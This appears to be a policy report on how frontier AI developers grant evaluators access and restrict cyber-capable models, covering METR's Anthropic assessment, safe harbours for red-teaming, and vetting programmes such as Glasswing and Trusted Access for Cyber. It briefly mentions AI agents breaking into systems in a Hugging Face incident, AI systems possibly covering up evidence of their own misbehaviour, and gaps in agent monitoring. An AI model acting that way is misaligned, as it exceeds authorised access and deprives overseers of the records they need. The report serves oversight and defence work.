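*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in set categories, and METR can comment publicly on what it removed. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

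OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. A delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that someone could use, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a model tends to deceive people, because users who knew could protect themselves. Embedded evaluators could ask for the 30-business-day limit that the EU's Code of Practice normally applies to testing after release.

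Apollo also agreed with OpenAI that the company may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, it could only say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of employees' mistaken claims, but it also gives management some control over how evaluators can use a warning from staff.

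The restriction on Transluce may matter even more. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. The case for embedding evaluators rests partly on the danger from models that companies use before releasing them, and Transluce can't tell the public anything about that danger. OpenAI presumably wants to keep competitors from learning what it has built, but it could do so and still let Transluce publish a general conclusion, such as whether the internal model deceived people more often than the released ones did.

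Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so at least one group outside OpenAI's management will see the evidence that the public doesn't. But the committee belongs to the foundation's board and is still part of OpenAI's own oversight.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An assessment that METR published on 5 November shows how these terms work in practice. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. The answer matters because if models help build better successors, AI could advance faster than companies or governments can test it.

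Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, just over eleven weeks. Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time employees, or roughly half a person-year. They held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

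Anthropic gave METR far more information than an ordinary evaluator gets. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR says that when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of existing company documents, written answers and interviews with key staff.

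METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the set categories it announced in October. The stay began two months before that announcement, so the two sides may have agreed on the terms earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster. METR published a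 table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The items it couldn't discuss included estimates of progress in Anthropic's methods, details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can still check part of the argument. The published evidence centres on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmark scores. METR used that index to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

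The published numbers alone are compatible with either a slight increase or nearly a tripling. Readers have to trust METR's judgment that the true increase is close to a doubling, that AI caused most of it and that no bottleneck will soon end it. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might interpret the redacted numbers differently, but outsiders cannot see them.

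METR was able to publish criticism of Anthropic despite the redactions. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company added that the

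speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate but misleading, and only someone who had read both versions could point this out.

The difference mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

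### The replies to Gyges

METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR has also reported that embedded testers found gaps in the internal systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. In March, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions, including whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. An evaluator that was simply protecting its friends would probably not have published all this.

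The record doesn't fully answer Gyges. METR's criticisms embarrassed Anthropic somewhat, but a finding that the company should stop using a profitable model would test the relationship much more. METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers can't know whether an evaluator softened a sentence to protect its access.

Gyges also considers METR far too small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six people METR has at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff, and they can't watch everything the company does, but they don't need to. Financial auditors check a sample of transactions, and a company that doesn't know which records an auditor will choose has a reason to keep all of them in order. This works only if the evaluators choose what to check, so a small team needs control over its scope even more than a large one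 does.

### Investigating an incident

An evaluator can plan an ordinary assessment months ahead, but after an incident the evidence already exists, and most of it is on the computers of the company that may be at fault. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for such cases. It listed the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings.

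In August METR published a *Brief independent investigation* of the Hugging Face incident, which covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Hugging Face's own records might have shown how the agents got in, but not why. To study that, investigators need the agents' written reasoning and their messages to each other. They may also want to rerun the model under the same conditions to see whether the behaviour was a one-off or happens regularly. Only the developer can provide these things, and its lawyers will worry that a frank report could help someone sue.

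Speed matters more in an investigation than in a planned assessment, because companies routinely delete old logs and update their models. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the tools that record it. If logs are missing, an investigator has to find out whether a person deleted them, a model did, or the company never kept them.

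After a plane crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board can take custody of the wreckage and subpoena records. METR had no such powers and depended on what OpenAI was willing to provide. An embedded team could start at once and would already know where the company keeps its records. Companies could also agree in advance to preserve all logs after a serious incident and give investigators access within a fixed number of days, since a company that has just had an accident is in a poor position to negotiate such terms fairly.

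### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei defended embedded evaluators by comparing them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station among a bank's employees. Gyges called the comparison a "malicious lie". It suggests more authority than METR has, though Amodei had not said that METR would have a regulator's powers. METR had earlier said it did not claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight.

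In the United States, federal law lets bank examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice and remove executives. The bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and could ask it to leave. If METR finds a serious danger, it can warn the company and then the public, but it can't order the company to act.

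METR is also freer than bank examiners to disclose what it finds. Examiners' reports are confidential, so a bank's customers usually don't learn what the examiners found. But examiners can get a problem fixed without telling anyone outside the bank, while METR's influence comes almost entirely from publication. A redaction therefore weakens METR much more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

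Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it quickly fix the problems they did identify. Examiners can also grow too friendly with the people they work beside. METR's staff would face that risk at Anthropic even if they had no friends there when they started.

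Gyges fears that voluntary evaluators will serve as an excuse to avoid real regulation. So far, it seems at least as likely that they will help bring it about. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI draft would be much closer to bank examiners than voluntary evaluators are. Mowshowitz uses METR's November assessment to argue for more government involvement. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the redacted evidence. Voluntary evaluators can't compel disclosure, but people with legal powers can use their reports to decide what to demand.

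### Researchers whom nobody invited

Many people who study AI models have no agreement with the developer. They buy an ordinary account and look for problems. They choose their own questions, publish what they like and owe the company nothing, which makes them more independent than any embedded team. But they get only black-box access to released models, and a company can close their accounts or threaten to sue them.

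Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers' terms of service forbid many of the things that safety researchers need to do, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. The terms exist to stop malicious users, but they can also frighten off people who would have reported a flaw. Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments:

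- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company promises not to suspend their accounts for that work.

The second is difficult because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, help decide who qualifies, and that companies give people who lose their accounts a fair way to appeal. A company that decided alone could reject its critics, much as it could when choosing an embedded evaluator.

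Longpre and another group of colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and a way to send each report to every affected company, because a prompt that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on another's.

A safe harbour could let uninvited researchers check some of what embedded evaluators publish, though it wouldn't help anyone examine training records or an internal model. Transluce's public results will concern released models, so other people could run similar tests on those models. If they got very different results, Transluce and OpenAI would have to explain why.

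### Audits with published levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare developers' practices with published standards. Each audit would have one of four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

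These levels measure how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion, whereas AL1 to AL3 measure the auditor's access. METR's November assessment shows why both matter. METR had unusually deep access, but it relied on data from Anthropic and interviews with Anthropic's staff, so a company determined to mislead METR might have succeeded. Brundage and colleagues regard the highest level as a long-term goal because the methods it would need don't yet exist.

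A published level would not stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Financial auditing has the same problem, because companies pay the firms that check their accounts. US law allows this for listed companies, but it requires them to be audited and makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. The firm must replace its lead partner on the audit after five years, and a public board inspects audit firms.

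AI companies could copy some of these rules without waiting for a law. Directors from outside management could choose the evaluator, approve its staff and settle disputes over redactions. OpenAI has partly done this by giving its Safety and Security Committee a role in disputes and a full copy of Transluce's findings, but the company still approves the evaluator's staff and decides what access they get.

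## How do developers decide who counts as a defender?

A developer can get to know each of the few organisations able to evaluate a frontier model, but there are too many defenders for that. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Some applicants will be criminals or spies.

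Developers often can't tell from a request alone whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and may then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, to prove that the flaw is serious and later to test the patch. An attacker wants the same program. Developers therefore judge the user as well as the request.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request from accounts that differed only in status. The request was for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help check for vulnerable versions instead. For a user whom OpenAI had approved for cyber work, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to attack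 a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group, prepared that attack too and broke into a test machine to check that it worked.

Developers largely block cyber work for the general public. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most of it. Blocking everyone would spare developers from judging users, but it would also stop the people who repair software, so developers make exceptions. Anthropic began by choosing which organisations to exempt, and OpenAI began by checking the identity of anyone who applied.

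### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing together with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Most of the others are large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco. The rest are the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

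Members could use the model on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks made with the system owner's permission. These tests use the same techniques as real attacks, so they are legitimate only with that permission. Choosing well-known organisations gave Anthropic some assurance that the permission was genuine.

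Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for members to use the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, the model would cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million tokens written. At those prices, a 100-million-token attempt like the ones in AISI's tests would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. A large software company could afford hundreds of such attempts, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software probably couldn't pay for one. Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply for access through a separate programme.

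On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access.

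These criteria measure how much depends on an organisation's software rather than how much help it needs, so a regional hospital would struggle to qualify however exposed its network was. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out that Anthropic didn't identify the new members or their countries. Outsiders therefore can't check how consistently it applied the criteria. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the new members included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

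### From a list to an application form

A week later, Anthropic released one model under two names, as its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for everyone, with safeguards that passed risky questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to Glasswing members first. From then on, anyone could use the model, and Anthropic's vetting decided who could use it with fewer safeguards.

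In August Anthropic tried to help defenders without deciding whether to trust each one. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from people who can instruct the model directly, and that someone who receives only a finished product, such as a patch or a security alert, has much less chance to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic therefore let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code and suggests repairs. It also began working with security firms to build the model into their products.

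This design lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. A company's code usually contains open-source components that thousands of other organisations also run. A customer who scans those components also learns about weaknesses in those organisations' systems. A list of weaknesses is useful to an attacker even without an exploit. The design also can't serve people whose job is to attack systems with permission, because they need to direct the model themselves.

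On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security professionals looser safeguards on less capable models. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), describes the three tiers:

- **Defense Access** is enough for monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply as well as organisations.
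- **Red Team Access** is for penetration testing and red teaming, in which testers imitate a real attacker to see how well an organisation defends itself. Only organisations can get it.
- **Specialized Access** is the highest tier, and existing Glasswing members move into it.

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, which until then had been available only to some vetted American organisations. At higher tiers, the model blocks less and Anthropic requires more identity checks and security controls. Members must let Anthropic retain their data. Those with Defense Access have until 15 December to adopt a login method that resists phishing and to stop using API keys, the long passwords that let software connect to the model. An attacker who stole a key could use the model without being vetted. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which security specialists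 accept closer surveillance in return for a model without its usual filters.

The price has also fallen 68% since Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models in November at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Organisations doing cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programme. In seven months, Anthropic went from inviting about 50 organisations to accepting applications, including some from individuals, an approach close to the one OpenAI started with.

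### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April it added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview. Some of OpenAI's partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate requests.

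Individuals prove their identity on an OpenAI web page, and companies ask their OpenAI representative to enrol a team. According to Botcrawl, a security blog, members willing to go through further checks could ask for a higher tier. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access where it could see less of what users were doing. Examples include customers with "zero data retention", which means OpenAI keeps no record of their requests, and customers who reach the model through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who is using it or why.

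By May, OpenAI's scheme had three levels. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals, for jobs such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for the few whose authorised work still ran into refusals, mainly penetration testers and red teams. OpenAI offered it first to defenders of critical infrastructure.

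OpenAI still blocked verified defenders from using GPT-5.5 to steal passwords, spread malicious software, hide inside a network or attack other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals using OpenAI's most permissive models also had to turn on stronger account security. Organisations could instead confirm that their staff already logged in with a phishing-resistant method.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. In May, then, OpenAI's vetting mistakes mostly affected how often a user met a refusal. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber, introduced in November, beats the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra at most security work, including work that Astra is willing to do. Vetting mistakes now matter more because they can leave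 a defender with a weaker model or give an attacker a stronger one.

OpenAI now runs the programme under Daybreak, its brand for security services. Daybreak Blue is for finding and patching flaws, while Daybreak Red gives access to more advanced or unpublished models for offensive testing. OpenAI has been careful in releasing GPT-6 Cyber, offering it first to a limited number of Red customers, with additional identity checks. Vetting customers doesn't prevent a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so that it would stay within the systems a tester had permission to attack.

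Defenders give up some control over their data to join. In late October OpenAI began telling members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Johnson reports that this angered users, who feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, replied that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. Records of this work are unusually sensitive because they may describe unfixed flaws.

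OpenAI selects some organisations much as Anthropic does, alongside an application process open to anyone. In June it started a scheme to put its tools into other security companies' products, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme*. In September it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government, describing the purpose as protecting civilian infrastructure. It also works with NATO, which has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

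### Google's head starts

Google has mostly restricted its models for short periods. In July, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented a model for finding, confirming and patching flaws. In September, Google opened the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes the program as giving governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's defensive tools.

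Google then used Fairwind to release its main models in stages. Gemini 4 Argon went first to a select group of defenders at the end of September. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they could use it without the usual guardrails. Gemini 4 Carbon followed in late October. Constantin (2026) noted in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that most people couldn't use the model, even though it had just taken first place on an important index.

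By 10 November, less than two weeks later, Google had opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs (2026), in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). It had added safeguards to the model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*. A short head start makes vetting mistakes less harmful to honest applicants, because a defender whom Google overlooks waits days instead of months. But it gives the chosen defenders little time to use their advantage.

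| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Cyber Verification Program, including former Glasswing members | Trusted Access for Cyber, including Daybreak Blue and Red | Fairwind |
| Who can get in | Individuals at the lowest tier, organisations at the others | Verified individuals and teams, with a small group for the strongest model | Governments and trusted partners |
| What members gain | Mythos models and fewer blocks | Fewer refusals, and for some a stronger cyber model | Early access, in Argon's case without guardrails |
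| Public alternative | Fable, the same model as Mythos with strong safeguards | General models with standard safeguards | The same main models, later |

### Differential access

The idea of favouring defenders in this way is older than any of the three programmes. Ee and colleagues named it "differential access" in 2025, in IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argued that developers could shift the balance between attack and defence by controlling who gets AI's cyber abilities and when. They described three approaches, which become stricter as the risk grows:

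- **Promote access.** For lower-risk abilities, the developer makes the tool widely available and encourages important defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access.** For medium-risk abilities, the developer controls distribution and gives priority to certain defenders.
- **Deny by default.** For the highest-risk abilities, which IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* compares to those of a nation-state, only selected defenders get access.

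The approach depends on the defender as well as the model. Ee and colleagues consider a defender's role and how mature its security is, because an organisation that can't protect its own accounts may leak whatever a developer gives it. Even under the strictest approach, denying access by default, some defenders get the tool. If a developer instead withholds a dangerous model from everyone, defenders learn nothing about the attacks they will face when someone else builds a similar one.

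In April, Glasswing was close to deny by default, while Trusted Access for Cyber is a form of managed access. A single model can fall under two approaches. Anthropic promotes Fable for ordinary programming but manages access to the same model's hacking skills under the name Mythos.

The scheme gives developers a direction but no threshold, so two companies can look at similar models and disagree about whether the risk is medium or high, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in April. The right answer also changes over time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027). Once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, refusing it to an unknown applicant no longer protects anyone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the period before that happens a "defender's window". A strict list therefore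 makes most sense early in the window. Anthropic's move from invitations to applications fits that pattern, though Anthropic may also have wanted more customers.

### How many attackers would a check let in?

Screening applicants involves a trade-off between keeping attackers out and letting defenders in. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 100 of them are malicious. If the developer's check rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest ones, the programme admits 5 attackers and 8,910 defenders, and turns away 990 defenders.

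Only about one in 1,800 admitted users is an attacker, so the check has worked well by most standards. But if each malicious applicant has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. A developer that verifies users on this scale has to assume that it has admitted an attacker and monitor members after they join.

Of the 1,085 people the developer turns away, 91% are honest, because honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone is dangerous, and if a programme lacks a good appeals process, most of the people it keeps out will be defenders.

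The table compares this check with a stricter one, with the same check facing more skilful attackers, and with a short list of 200 applicants whom the developer picks by hand. It assumes that the developer makes no mistakes with the short list.

| | Attackers admitted | Defenders admitted | Defenders left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 95% of attackers and 10% of defenders | 5 | 8,910 | 990 |
| Rejects 99% of attackers and 40% of defenders | 1 | 5,940 | 3,960 |
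| Rejects 80% of attackers and 10% of defenders | 20 | 8,910 | 990 |
| Short list of 200 | 0 | 200 | 9,700 |

Compared with the short list, the original check admits 8,710 more defenders and 5 more attackers, or about 1,740 extra defenders for each extra attacker. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the model can do. If it could help one person shut down a power grid, no number of extra defenders may be enough to justify the risk. If it only saves a competent attacker a few days of work, broad verification is clearly better. This supports the basic idea of differential access, that developers should be stricter with more dangerous abilities.

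Counting attackers also understates the problem, because the five who get through are likely to be the most capable of the hundred. A teenager with a false name will probably fail an identity check, but a foreign intelligence service can set up a real company, hire real staff and wait.

Counting defenders has the opposite flaw, since it treats them all as equally important. A team at Apple or Microsoft that fixes one vulnerability may protect hundreds of millions of people, while the 9,700 applicants left off the short list may each protect a few thousand. That strengthens the case for the short list, at least for widely used software. But the short list doesn't help protect code that a hospital or a small bank wrote for itself, because companies like Microsoft won't scan it.

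A short list of approved organisations can also give many people access, because the developer vets the organisation but its employees use the model. If 200 organisations each let 50 people use it, 10,000 people have access, and the developer may know few of them. If one in 2,000 would misuse it, that includes five bad users, as many as got through the original check. The main difference is that an employer can supervise its staff and has a reputation to lose, whereas an individual applicant may be accountable to no one.

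### The argument over short lists

The strongest reason for a short list is that the developer can monitor everyone on it. With 200 members, Anthropic could ask each one about its security, notice unusual behaviour and call someone who knew the purpose of the work. OpenAI has thousands of members, so it has to leave much of this to software. A developer with a short list also relies less on its safeguards. In June Anthropic admitted that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

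IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* accepts that Glasswing's big partners benefit all defenders, because so many people use their products. But it objects that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved, and that developers design these programmes without classified intelligence about what attackers are doing. Glasswing's June expansion partly addressed the first objection by adding power and water suppliers. The second is harder for a company to fix alone, which is one argument for giving governments a say in who gets access.

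A short list also favours companies that are already large. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco all sell security products, and a smaller competitor without Mythos Preview had to compete with firms that had it. Speaking for OpenAI in April, Matin told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this position, since broader access brings it more customers, and it also picks some winners when it decides who gets GPT-6 Cyber first. Still, a two-person security firm could get access through OpenAI's lower tiers at a time when it couldn't through Glasswing.

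Broad verification is limited because identity is a poor guide to intent. A passport shows who someone is, and a job at a security company shows they have a reason to ask about exploits, but neither shows what they will do with the answer. Verification works better as a deterrent, because a person who has given their real name can lose their account or face prosecution. That should discourage many ordinary criminals, but it does little to deter a government hacker whose state will protect them, or someone using a stolen account.

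Developers can check what a user has permission to test, as well as who the user is. A penetration tester normally has a contract that names the systems to attack, and a website's owner can prove control of the site by placing a code on it. If a developer limited its most permissive model to systems that users had shown they were allowed to test, a dishonest user could do less damage. This would inconvenience researchers who look for flaws in widely used software, because they often have no contract with anyone. OpenAI has said it expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying organisations and defining their approved uses.

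Some defenders would get little from either design. Members of the group that coined "differential access" argue in Lawfare that neither company has a concrete strategy for turning access into better defence at the organisations that need it most. A water utility with one IT employee might pass every check and still have nobody with time to run the model or act on its findings.

Both companies have since begun to offer practical help as well as access. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised use, training and technical support for essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). In October Anthropic (2026) started a programme to send engineers to work on site at organisations protecting power grids, water systems and transport networks, and launched a free service that regularly scans open-source projects. Such help reaches fewer organisations than access by application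 can, because helping each utility takes people as well as a model.

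## Does early access for defenders make software safer?

Early access has made some software safer, mainly where a company searches its own code for flaws and has staff to fix them. Open-source software that volunteers maintain has benefited much less so far, because AI models find flaws in it several times faster than people fix them.

Developers justify early access with a head-start argument. If defenders get a powerful model some months before attackers get anything similar, they can repair the flaws that attackers would have used. The argument has four premises:

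1. Defenders will find the important flaws first.
2. Fixes will reach users before the head start ends.
3. Attackers will lack equally good tools in the meantime.
4. The restricted model will not leak.

These can hold to different degrees, and a short or leaky head start may still be better than giving everyone the model on the same day. But attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, so people who are slow to update could be worse off than if nobody had looked for it.

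### What Project Glasswing found

On 22 May 2026 Anthropic reported that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, most of them within a month. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual.

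The partners made these counts themselves, and outsiders can't check most of them. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects to this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, and also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's comparison is some evidence against the second claim, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

The results for open-source projects are easier to follow because Anthropic scans those projects itself and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the first figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the count in November.

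| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

The first row contains possible flaws identified by Claude. Anthropic passes some of them to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. The May update gave more detail on flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from the same firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

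The 94.2% cannot be assumed to hold for all 37,966 findings, because the firms have reviewed only 17% of them and Anthropic gives priority to those that look serious. The figure also includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

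VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reads the same records much less favourably. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put this broader count at 421 in September. It rose by 208 in about two months, so repairs were slow but had not stalled.

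Garrity also treats a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,650, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The jump shows that Claude often found the same bug twice, and Anthropic admits that it had counted many of the repeats as separate reports to maintainers. Garrity's September article gives better evidence for his worry, as it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

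### Were they the important flaws?

Claude tends to overrate the severity of what it finds. In September, among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

VulnCheck also credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and knows of only two that attackers have used. Garrity concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But the low number could mean either that the flaws were unimportant or that defenders fixed them before attackers could use them.

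A bigger difficulty for the first premise is that an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker's model finds five of them at random. If defenders have already fixed 60, there is only a 7% chance that all five are among the fixed ones. If defenders have fixed 95, the chance is 77%. Under these assumptions, a half-finished clean-up gives little protection, and most of the benefit comes from the later repairs. In reality, similar models probably find many of the same flaws, which makes the early repairs more valuable than this example suggests.

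### From a finding to a patch

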